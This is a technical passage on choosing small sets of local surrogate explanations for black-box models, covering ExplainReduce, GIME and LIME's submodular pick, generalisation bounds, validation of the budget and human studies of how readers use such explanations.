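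Methods that learn their surrogates also have fewer inputs to fit each surrogate to as the budget grows. Gao and colleagues' newsgroup data has 1,079 training messages, which is about 108 per surrogate with ten surrogates and about 43 with 25. Each surrogate can use up to 50 words, and 50 weights are generally enough to fit 43 messages exactly, whatever $f$ returns for them. GIME also fits perturbed versions of each message, which helps, but removing words from a message doesn't show how $f$ reacts to words that were never in it. ExplainReduce avoids this problem because it doesn't refit its surrogates when the budget grows.

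### A bound for selecting from a pool

Even the best-fit loss is usually lower on the inputs used for selection than on new ones, because the algorithm chooses a set that suits those inputs. A standard argument from learning theory bounds the difference if the pool of $m$ surrogates is fixed in advance, the $n$ inputs used for selection are fresh, independent draws from the same distribution as future inputs, and every loss lies between 0 and $B$.

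Consider first a single set $S$ that someone picked before seeing the $n$ inputs. Let $\hat{\mathcal L}(S)$ be its average best-fit loss on them and $\mathcal L(S)$ its expected best-fit loss on a new input. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

$$P\bigl(\mathcal L(S)-\hat{\mathcal L}(S)>t\bigr)\le e^{-2nt^2/B^2}$$

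In reality, the algorithm picks the set after seeing the inputs, so the limit has to hold for every set it could have picked. There are at most $(em/K)^K$ sets of $K$ surrogates. The probability that the limit fails for at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$\left(\frac{em}{K}\right)^{K}e^{-2nt^2/B^2}$$

Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every set of $K$ surrogates satisfies

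$$\mathcal L(S)\le\hat{\mathcal L}(S)+B\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(em/K)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a pool of 500, a budget of five, 1,000 inputs and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is $28.0+3.0=31.0$. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of $0.125B$. The table shows how the margin changes with the budget and the number of inputs, for the same pool and $\delta$.

| Budget $K$ | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
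|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.071B$ | $0.023B$ |
| 5 | $0.125B$ | $0.039B$ |
| 10 | $0.161B$ | $0.051B$ |
| 20 | $0.209B$ | $0.066B$ |

The bound holds for every set at once, so it applies whether a greedy algorithm, an exact solver or a person made the selection. It is rather loose. If the loss is the share of inputs with the wrong label, then $B=1$, and a set that is wrong on 10% of the known inputs could be wrong on up to 22.5% of new ones. The actual difference between the two error rates will usually be smaller, because the bound must hold even for the least favourable pool.

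The size of the pool has little effect on the margin. For five surrogates, a pool of 5,000 raises it from $0.125B$ to only $0.146B$. Adding inputs has a larger effect, and about 6,200 inputs bring the margin down to $0.05B$. More inputs are often easy to obtain, since measuring fidelity requires only the outputs of $f$ and no true labels.

### Where the bound doesn't apply

Surrogates have to be selected using different data from the data they were fitted to. Suppose a surrogate matches $f$ on every input it was fitted to and returns nonsense elsewhere. If selection uses those same inputs, the surrogate's measured loss is zero, and adding more inputs that it was also fitted to would not reveal the problem.

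Seppäläinen and colleagues use the same data to build the pool and to select from it, so the bound doesn't apply directly to ExplainReduce. It can be adapted for LIME surrogates, because each one depends on only one of the known inputs, provided that LIME's sampling settings don't depend on the others. For any given set of $K$ surrogates, the remaining $n-K$ inputs weren't used to build them, so the same argument works with $n-K$ in place of $n$. This doesn't work for SLISEMAP, where every surrogate depends on all the known inputs. The black box should also have been trained on other data, since models often behave differently on their own training inputs, for instance by being more confident.

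A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the best-fit loss, not assignment loss. ExplainReduce's rule gives each input the surrogate chosen for the nearest known input. Each known input is its own nearest neighbour, so it always gets the surrogate that fits it best, and the data used for selection therefore can't be used to detect assignment loss.

The bound also holds for rules that the set itself determines, such as using the surrogate in the set whose original input is closest. Each set still has one loss between 0 and $B$ on every input, so the same derivation applies. Learning a rule from the $n$ inputs adds possibilities that the bound doesn't account for.

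### Learning theory for local surrogates

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) studies the related problem that surrogates may fit the sample used to build them better than they fit new inputs. This can happen because some methods, such as MAPLE, fit all their surrogates to the same finite sample of real inputs, giving more weight to those near the input being explained.

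To measure this, they take a real input $x$, pick a random point $x'$ near it, and test the surrogate built for $x'$ on $x$:

$$\mathrm{MNF}=E_{x}\,E_{x'\text{ near }x}\bigl[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr]$$

They call this mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, although it measures error, so lower is better. It is in effect generalised fidelity with each input assigned the surrogate of a random neighbour.

They prove that, with high probability, this error on new inputs is at most the error on the sample plus a term of order $\rho R\ln n$. Here $R$ measures how flexible the surrogates are, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and $\sqrt n$ if they are completely separate. When they are completely separate, the extra term doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the bound is useless.

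In a simplified case where every neighbourhood contains a share $q$ of the data, $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt q$. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the extra term is then

$$\rho R\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}$$

so it depends on $qn$, the number of inputs in each neighbourhood. With 10,000 inputs and neighbourhoods that each contain 1% of them, the term is about 0.1, as if the whole sample had only 100 inputs.

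Their experiments support this. They trained neural networks on several regression datasets, fitted linear surrogates to half of the held-out data and tested them on the other half. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error rose steadily on the half used for fitting, but on the other half it always fell over some range of widths. The narrowest neighbourhoods therefore did not give the best results on new inputs.

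The theorem concerns a collection with a surrogate at every point, so it doesn't directly cover a set of five. The closest result for a set is a short calculation in the appendix. It divides the input space into $K$ regions that are given in advance, with one simple surrogate in each. If the regions have equal numbers of inputs, each surrogate learns from $n/K$ of them, and the term for flexibility grows to the order of

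$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

Going from five surrogates to 20 doubles it. This confirms that dividing the data among more surrogates makes each one less reliable, and shows how quickly. But the calculation assumes that the regions are given and that every input goes to the right one, so it doesn't cover learned regions, as in GIME, or assignment loss.

The main theorem has other limits. It requires that other data determine $f$ and the neighbourhoods, and it guarantees only an average, so the surrogate used for a particular input may still be poor. In high dimensions, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) gives an earlier bound, also for local linear surrogates, that assumes the outputs of $f$ have limited variance within each neighbourhood.

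### Real inputs or perturbed ones

LIME can draw as many perturbed samples as it likes, so it need not overfit a small sample. However, a surrogate can fit the perturbed samples well and still be wrong on real inputs. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues give an example with two features, which is easiest to see with specific numbers. Let

$$f(x)=x_1-2x_1x_2^2$$

and suppose that $x_2=0$ for every real input, so that $f$ simply returns $x_1$. If the perturbed samples vary both features around zero with a variance of 1, the best linear surrogate gives $x_1$ a coefficient of $-1$. It returns $-x_1$ for every real input, which is the wrong line from the $|x|$ example again, with a squared error of $(2x_1)^2$. No amount of perturbed data would correct it.

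The choice of test inputs therefore matters. Seppäläinen and colleagues measure the loss on real held-out inputs. Gao and colleagues measure it on perturbed points around held-out inputs, so a surrogate may score better for matching $f$ where no real data occur. Real inputs have a drawback too. If a third feature, $x_3$, always equals $x_1$ in the data, a surrogate that returns $x_3$ has the same loss as one that returns $x_1$, even though $f$ does not depend on $x_3$.

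### Five surrogates against 500

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on six regression and six classification datasets, with between 2,059 and 266,421 inputs each. The loss on unseen inputs fell quickly with the first few surrogates and levelled off after about five. On most datasets, the loss with five surrogates was close to that of a pool of 500, and sometimes lower. The two objectives that account for the loss did better than maximum coverage, and all three did better than picking surrogates at random.

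Five surrogates can be more faithful on unseen inputs than the full pool they were selected from. The pool's best-fit loss can't be higher than that of any set selected from it, so its disadvantage must come from how surrogates are assigned to new inputs. With the full pool, a new input presumably gets the surrogate built for its nearest neighbour, which only had to fit the area around that neighbour. A selected surrogate already fits many inputs, so a slightly wrong assignment does less damage.

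The pool of surrogates doesn't need to be large. When the researchers drew random samples from the pool and selected five surrogates from each, the loss on unseen inputs soon levelled off as the samples grew. They therefore use a pool of 500 surrogates by default, even for datasets with many thousands of inputs.

These results depend on a rule that searches all the known inputs for the nearest one, so someone with only the five surrogates would probably do worse. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has obvious limitations and recommend using whatever distance suits the data. The coverage figures come from the known inputs, so they don't measure how many new inputs would get a surrogate within the tolerance when a rule chooses it.

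### Other selection methods on the same test

On Adult, ExplainReduce with the balanced objective also matched or beat LIME's submodular pick, GLocalX and the integer programme by Li, Cummings and Mintz on unseen inputs. The comparison with GLocalX is not very informative, because individual rules predicted so poorly that every method needed only a few of them to match the full set. The comparison is also not well suited to the integer programme, because it averages the loss over all test inputs, including any outside every ball, for which that method would give no explanation.

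The tests comparing greedy with exact selection also included unseen inputs. The table shows the average losses for two of the datasets when both methods minimised the loss.

| | Greedy, known inputs | Exact, known inputs | Greedy, unseen inputs | Exact, unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Second dataset | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The average ratio of greedy to exact loss fell from 1.25 on the known inputs to 1.11 on the unseen ones for the first dataset, and from 2.08 to 1.20 for the second. The absolute gap shrank only from about 0.04 to about 0.03 on both datasets, so Seppäläinen and colleagues overstate the change when they describe the differences as vanishing. The ratios fell mainly because both methods had higher losses on unseen inputs, which made a similar gap a smaller share of the loss. Still, 0.03 is small next to standard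 deviations of 0.17 to 0.29, and a better pool or assignment rule will probably reduce the loss on new inputs more than an exact solver would.

### When one global surrogate does better

On Adult's unseen inputs, the single linear model had a lower average loss than the full sets of local surrogates. It had no assignment loss, so its average could be lower even with a much higher best-fit loss.

The global model could have a lower average loss than the local set while covering only about 60% of inputs, because coverage ignores how far a loss exceeds the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the global model has a loss of 0.01 on 60% of inputs and 0.1 on the rest. The local set has a loss of 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%, where the rule picks a poor surrogate. The local set then covers 90% of inputs and the global model 60%, but the global model's average loss is 0.046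 and the local set's is 0.059.

Poor results can come from the surrogates themselves as well as from how inputs are assigned to them. *LIMIS*, a paper about choosing which training inputs to fit a local surrogate to, tests LIME by fitting a new surrogate for every test input, so no rule has to choose between existing ones. On Adult, LIME's surrogates matched the four black boxes poorly, with values between 0.25 and 0.50 on a measure calculated like $R^2$. MAPLE, which fits its surrogates to real inputs, scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on the same measure. LIME's surrogates also predicted people's true incomes less well than one global decision tree. A better assignment rule won't fix poor results if the surrogates in the pool are as weak as LIME's were here.

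A global surrogate can also be enough when the task is simple. Li, Cummings and Mintz found that their combined local surrogates did not outperform two kinds of global decision tree on fidelity or coverage when the black box only predicted whether someone had Parkinson's disease. The local surrogates had higher fidelity only in the multi-class cases.

### GIME gets worse beyond 15

Gao and colleagues varied the number of surrogates from five to 25 on the newsgroup data. GIME's fidelity on unseen messages improved at first, then slowly declined beyond 15 surrogates. It stayed better than the other methods' fidelity throughout, but the decline shows that adding surrogates can reduce fidelity even for a method that learns its assignment rule.

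The experiment doesn't show why fidelity declines above 15 surrogates. The surrogates may get worse because each has fewer than 72 messages on average, or more inputs could be assigned to the wrong surrogate because the memberships have to distinguish more regions. Reporting the best-fit loss on the test messages would have separated the two explanations. If that loss kept falling, the decline would come from wrong assignments, and if it rose, the surrogates would be getting worse. The figure of 15 comes from a single dataset with 358 test messages, so it isn't a general recommendation.

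Memberships might also warn a user about unreliable assignments. As the membership threshold for coverage rose until only 20% of messages were covered, GIME's fidelity on the covered messages improved steadily, whereas MAPLE's did not always improve. A user of GIME could therefore leave out inputs with low memberships. The improvement doesn't prove that those inputs had the wrong surrogates, because inputs near a boundary may be harder for any surrogate to fit.

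The rule for assigning surrogates to new inputs matters for other methods too. In Gao and colleagues' tests, LIME did best with the surrogate that used the most features present in the input, while the other methods did best with the one for the closest example or group centre.

### No direct comparison of GIME and ExplainReduce

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between learning surrogates and regions jointly and selecting surrogates from a pool. Seppäläinen and colleagues neither test nor cite GIME, although ExplainReduce came out several years after it.

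The published figures can't settle the question because GIME's are root mean square errors on perturbed points, while ExplainReduce's are squared errors or Hellinger distances on real inputs. The datasets, black boxes and assignment rules also differ. A fair test would use the same black box, type of surrogate, budget and unseen inputs for both methods, and would try each set of surrogates with both assignment rules. If ExplainReduce's surrogates did as well as GIME's when given learned regions, a user could select surrogates from a pool first and learn the regions afterwards, which would be simpler.

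### Choosing the number of surrogates

Neither the selection data nor the bound can show when assignment loss starts to outweigh the gain from another surrogate, so the sensible way to choose $K$ is to measure the loss on validation data. Researchers already choose similar settings this way. Gao and colleagues tune GIME's settings on validation data, and *LIMIS* uses cross-validation to set the penalty that controls how many training inputs each surrogate learns from.

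The procedure for a pool is straightforward:

1. Divide the inputs that $f$ was not trained on into three parts, for selection, validation and a final test.
2. Build the pool and run the greedy algorithm on the selection data up to the largest budget a reader would accept, such as 20. The first $K$ surrogates it picks are its solution for a budget of $K$, so one run is enough.
3. For each $K$, fix the assignment rule that readers will actually use. If it is a decision tree, fit it to the selection data.
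4. Query $f$ on the validation inputs and calculate the best-fit loss and the loss under the rule.
5. Pick the smallest $K$ whose loss under the rule is close to the lowest.

A method such as GIME has to learn a new set for each $K$, which takes longer, but the other steps are the same. The results might look like these invented ones:

| $K$ | Best-fit loss | Assignment loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
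| 1 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.058 |

Eight surrogates have the lowest total, but the total for five is only 0.001 higher. If the standard error of the lowest total is 0.003, this difference is too small to separate them, and five is the better choice because there is less to read. Choosing by best-fit loss alone would have given 20, which is no better than three under the rule.

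Based on the two columns, the whole loss with one surrogate comes from the surrogate itself. With 20, about three quarters of the loss comes from assignment, so it makes sense to look for a clearer description of the regions before adding more surrogates to the pool.

Validation also gives a tighter guarantee than the selection bound. There are now only 20 candidates, one for each budget, instead of billions of possible sets. The same argument with 1,000 validation inputs and $\delta=0.05$ gives a margin of

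$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(20/0.05)}{2\times1000}}\approx0.055B$$

which is less than half of $0.125B$. It also covers assignment loss, because the rules were fixed before anyone used the validation inputs. It doesn't matter whether the pool came from the selection data, as long as the validation data played no part in building it.

The chosen set's validation loss will still be slightly too low, because the user picked the set partly for that result. The final test inputs, used only once, give a fair estimate. With small datasets, such as the fuel-economy data with its 59 test cars, a single split may leave too few inputs to compare budgets reliably. Cross-validation, which repeats the procedure with different parts of the data held out, uses the inputs more efficiently.

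## What a small set tells its reader

Fidelity on validation data measures how well a set of surrogates predicts the black box when a computer picks the surrogate and does the arithmetic. A reader has to do both themselves. The reader may also want to judge which of two models is better or learn which features $f$ depends on, and fidelity on unseen inputs doesn't directly measure how well the set serves those purposes. A surrogate can match $f$ closely while using the wrong features. It can also expose a fault even if the match is poor.

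### Predicting the black box

Researchers usually test how well people can predict a model's output by forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and guess the output. Counterfactual simulation is a harder version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes it as a task in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what the model does when the input changes.

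Gao and colleagues used forward simulation to test GIME. They hired five native English speakers, who studied each method's surrogates and the descriptions of where each surrogate applies. For every method, each person then received five test inputs, matched each one to a surrogate and predicted the output of $f$. They predicted BERT's label for film reviews (the Polarity data) and one of four ranges of fuel economy for cars. Each score is out of 25.

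| Task | GIME | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Match a review to its surrogate | 23 (92%) | 19 (76%) |
| Predict the label of a review | 21 (84%) | 19 (76%) |
| Match a car to its surrogate | 24 (96%) | 21 (84%) |
| Predict the range for a car | 23 (92%) | 20 (80%) |

The difference between 84% and 76% in label prediction is two answers. If two equally good methods had 40 right answers out of 50 between them, chance alone would separate them by two or more answers about 73% of the time. A study would need roughly 390 independent answers per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. GIME came first on all four measures, which is more persuasive than any single gap, but the same five people produced all the answers, so one careful or careless person could affect every row.

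The study also did not test people without explanations. This matters for the reviews, because anyone who reads that a plot is ridiculous can guess that BERT labelled the review negative. GIME's surrogates agreed with BERT at only 77% of the points around the test reviews, so people may have reached 84% partly by using their own judgement. The cars are a better test, since few people can guess a model's fuel-economy prediction from common sense.

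Asking for predictions both with and without the explanation would separate the two influences. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this design to measure how much language models' explanations of their own answers improve prediction accuracy. Some researchers save money by replacing people with a language model, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated readers can bypass the explanations too.

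*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* reports a larger test of MAME, which merges local surrogates into a tree. Thirty data scientists from three technology companies acted as loan officers. The black box was a random forest that predicted from 22 financial features whether someone would repay a loan. Each participant saw four explanations from one of three methods, assigned ten applications to those explanations, and guessed the forest's predicted probability of repayment.

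| Method | Mean squared error of the guesses | Applications assigned correctly, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MAME | 0.033 | 7.5 |
| LIME's submodular pick | 0.110 | 2.9 |
| LIME surrogates merged without regard to $f$ | 0.109 | 0.7 |

An error of 0.033 means that guesses were typically off by about 18 percentage points, compared with 33 for the other two methods. Although there were only ten people per method, the differences in error are unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.002$). The other methods did badly. Picking one of four groups at random would get 2.5 applications right, so a score of 0.7 suggests that people's idea of similarity conflicted with the method's. If the forest's probabilities were evenly spread between 0 and 1, always answering 50% would give an error of 0.083, lower than the error for either of the other methods. The study shows that some four-explanation summaries are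 much easier to use than others. It had no group that saw no explanation, so it doesn't show how much people learned from MAME's summary.

### Reading errors

People make mistakes when they apply a surrogate, even when they have only one and so can't pick the wrong one. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) measured these mistakes with 340 participants. The black boxes were small neural networks that classified mushrooms or wines from six features. Participants saw a global surrogate, either a shallow decision tree or a list of linear weights, and the researchers chose the trials so that the surrogate matched the network on 90% of them.

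Because the surrogate was imperfect, someone who applied it perfectly would have scored 90%. With the surrogate in view, people who had the tree scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine, and people who had the weights scored 65.6% on mushrooms. Reading errors therefore lowered scores by a further 11 to 24 percentage points. The loss is probably larger in the general population, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

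The best format depended on the task. When people had to use the surrogate from memory, the score with the tree fell to 63.9% on both datasets, while people who had learned the weights scored 72.3% on wine. A printed summary can therefore use rules, but someone who has to remember the summary may do better with weights, at least where $f$ is close to linear.

Participants also had to change one feature so that the network's prediction flipped. On the wine data, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials when shown the weights and 26.8% when shown the tree. Some failures come from the surrogate, because a change that crosses its decision boundary may not cross the network's. The 90% match applied to the original inputs, not the edited ones.

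Raising an explanation's score doesn't always help its reader either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people saw line charts with a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined an AI's decision. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew the right stretch and could control how much of the highlighting overlapped with it. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the decision on 20 more, where guessing would score 50%.

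| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. With 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, although the group's predictions were hardly better than chance. These explanations were highlights for single inputs, so the thresholds don't carry over to sets of surrogates. But the study is a good reason not to assume that readers will notice a small gain in fidelity.

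*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 participants tried to predict the behaviour of image classifiers. Uninformative explanations lowered their accuracy, which suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. This supports leaving an input unexplained when it is unclear which surrogate in the set applies.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations improved people's understanding of the model in some studies but only added to their workload in others. They helped in tasks such as judging the risk of reoffending, where people can't easily see how the data lead to the prediction, but had no effect where people could check a prediction by reading the text. This again suggests that film reviews are a poor choice for testing whether a summary helps.

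### Finding a bad model

In the human experiments with LIME's submodular pick, which selects explanations that together contain many important features, people compared and repaired classifiers rather than predicting their outputs. LIME's developers trained two classifiers to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, one on the original messages and the other on a version without many of the misleading words. They tested both on ordinary held-out messages and on a separate collection of web pages about the same two subjects.

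| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers had the higher score on the usual test accuracy. In each condition, 100 crowd workers saw six explanations of six words each for both classifiers and said which would work better in the real world. Most chose the better, cleaned classifier, and considerably more did so when submodular pick had selected the explanations than when they were selected at random.

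In a second experiment, ten workers each read ten explanations and marked words for the classifier to ignore. The developers retrained the classifier for each worker, showed every new version to five more people, and repeated this once, which produced 250 classifiers. With submodular pick, people removed an average of 200 words per classifier, against 157 with random selection, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate on the web pages. People largely agreed about what to remove, as at least half of them marked 174 of the 200 words.

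Neither task requires a faithful set. A worker who sees "Posting" in an explanation knows that something is wrong, even if the surrogate predicts $f$ badly on most other messages. The set only has to show the reader a word that $f$ really uses.

In the best-known of these tests, the developers deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. The developers also chose the ten pictures by hand, so the result supports local explanations in general more than it supports any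 method of selecting them.

Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest also using a selected set to look for unusual observations. If none of the surrogates fits a new observation, or the one that fits differs from the one that fits similar inputs, the observation may be an outlier. A set built for high coverage is less useful for finding rare faults in $f$. If a fault affects 2% of inputs, a set that covers 95% of inputs can leave out all the affected ones.

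### Learning what the black box depends on

People can predict a model's decisions well without knowing how it works. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting predicted at least 80% of the decisions. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 described it correctly. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none, though some of these 11 may have understood the pattern but been unable to put it into words.

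The same is true of surrogates. Suppose two normally distributed features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and let

$$f(x)=\frac{|x_1+x_2|}{2}$$

The budget is two surrogates with one feature each, and the reader knows to switch between them where $x_1+x_2=0$. At least three sets fit equally well:

| Surrogate when $x_1+x_2<0$ | Surrogate otherwise | What a reader would conclude |
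|---|---|---|
| $-x_1$ | $x_1$ | Only $x_1$ matters |
| $-x_2$ | $x_2$ | Only $x_2$ matters |
| $-x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ matters in one region and $x_2$ in the other |

In every case, the surrogate differs from $f$ by half the difference between the two features, so the mean squared error is

$$E\left[\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}\right)^2\right]=\frac{1+1-2\times0.98}{4}=0.01$$

which is an $R^2$ of about 0.97. All three conclusions are false, because $f$ depends equally on both features everywhere. The last one is especially tempting, since people read a set of regional surrogates precisely to see how the regions differ. In the fuel-economy example, GIME's surrogates gave weight to the number of cylinders in two groups of cars but hardly any in the others. Cars with more cylinders also tend to have larger engines and weigh more, so part of this contrast could reflect which of several related features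 each surrogate happened to use. The check by Gao and colleagues on correlations within the groups makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Allowing both features in each surrogate helps only a little. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are then exact, but weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have an error of 0.0016, which is easy to miss when the fit is imperfect for other reasons. Telling the sets apart requires querying $f$ where the features disagree. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the true output is 0, while every one-feature surrogate in the table returns 1 or $-1$. Such inputs almost never occur in the data, so all three sets still have high fidelity on real inputs.

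The features that $f$ depends on can also differ from the features that carry information about the outcome. Let $x_1$ be a signal plus noise, let $x_2$ be the noise alone, and let $f(x)=x_1-x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. A correct linear surrogate gives $x_2$ a weight of $-1$, although $x_2$ by itself carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats such weights as false positives and removes them by measuring how each feature varies with the surrogate's output. In this example, the method gives $x_2$ a value of zero. That is right for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to the signal, but wrong for an engineer who wants to know what happens to $f$ when $x_2$ changes.

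Expert knowledge can help decide between rival accounts. In the oil-pump study from *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (MAME), the black box predicted a type of failure from sensor readings at 2,500 wells. MAME formed two groups with the same type of pump, and an expert recognised that the two groups' pumps came from different manufacturers. This is some evidence that the groups were real, because MAME had no data on manufacturers and used only its usual links between wells with neighbouring predictions. In a second run, the researchers supplied the expert's four manufacturer groups as links between wells, and MAME returned those four groups, which shows only that the method can follow such guidance.

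### Different runs, different sets

Which of several equally good sets a reader sees can also depend on chance. In the correlated example, suppose LIME fits one surrogate on each side of the boundary, varies the two features independently and limits each surrogate to one feature. Both features have the same effect on $f$, so the random perturbations determine which one LIME picks. The two surrogates will use different features half the time, and a new random seed can change which feature each one uses.

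Seppäläinen and colleagues describe this lack of uniqueness as common to local surrogates and cite several papers that try to fix LIME's instability. Selecting from a pool doesn't remove the problem. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* warns users to treat its trees with caution if the underlying local explanations are unreliable. Clustering adds its own instability, as it did for CohEx, and the choice of explainer can change which features appear, as it can for CFIRE.

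Stable fidelity is no reassurance here, since the three sets in the correlated example have identical errors and give three different accounts of $f$.

There is some evidence that surrogates with similar predictions usually have similar explanations. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared many surrogates of one computer simulation and found a correlation of around 85% between the similarity of their predictions and the similarity of their SHAP explanations. Two surrogates could still have similar predictions but different explanations, and the comparison didn't involve sets of local surrogates.

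### Reporting the spread

One reply is that disagreement among good surrogates is useful information, so a summary should include it. Seppäläinen and colleagues propose treating all the surrogates in the pool that fit an input as samples from its possible explanations. The spread of their coefficients could give something like a confidence interval. The redundancy measured on the Boston housing data suggests that a pool often contains enough surrogates for this.

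Suppose the surrogates that fit an input in the correlated example are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from 0 to 1, which gives the reader good reason not to trust either. But they add up to 1 in every surrogate, so the reader learns more from being told that the features have a combined weight of 1 and that the data don't show how to divide it.

This spread isn't a confidence interval. A looser tolerance admits more surrogates and makes it wider. Surrogates built from overlapping data are not independent samples, and if the explainer is biased, they may all have the same wrong coefficient. A surrogate can also fit one input by accident, as the flat line fits $|x|$ at $x=0.5$, and its coefficients then widen the spread needlessly. Requiring each surrogate to fit the input's neighbours as well would exclude most such accidents.

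A user can check the selected set in a similar way by building the pool with several random seeds and at least two explainers, then noting which features and signs recur. *Context-Adaptive Inference* also recommends reporting where local and global surrogates disagree and marking the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable. All this gives the reader more to take in, so it probably makes sense to show the spread only for coefficients that change sign or disappear between runs.

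### Which models researchers have tested

Most of the evidence comes from tables of data and small text classifiers. Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on 12 datasets, all of them tables with 7 to 57 columns, including a spam dataset that describes each email by a fixed list of numbers. The black boxes were random forests for four datasets, neural networks for four, and boosted ensembles or support vector regression for the rest. LIME's pick has been tested with people on text classifiers, and the largest black box in GIME's experiments was BERT, from 2018. Gao and colleagues could not run MAME on their text datasets because it needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory on their server.

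The main experiments with LIME's pick, MAME, GIME and ExplainReduce do not include a current large language model. One related paper, *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), fits surrogates to a language model's estimates of kidney function, lung function and stroke risk. Ordinary surrogates can imitate numerical predictions like these, but fitting a surrogate to each task is a different problem from selecting a few local ones.

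Selection should work on a language model if the task is narrow enough. A researcher could give the model loan applications in a fixed format, record the probability that it answers "approve", and compute the loss of every surrogate on every application as usual. Open-ended answers are much harder, because a surrogate would need to produce text, and the loss would need to account for texts that differ in wording but not in meaning. Words are also difficult to use as features, since the same word can play a different role in each prompt. A set selected for loan applications might be faithful and easy to read, but it would not show how the model answers anything else.
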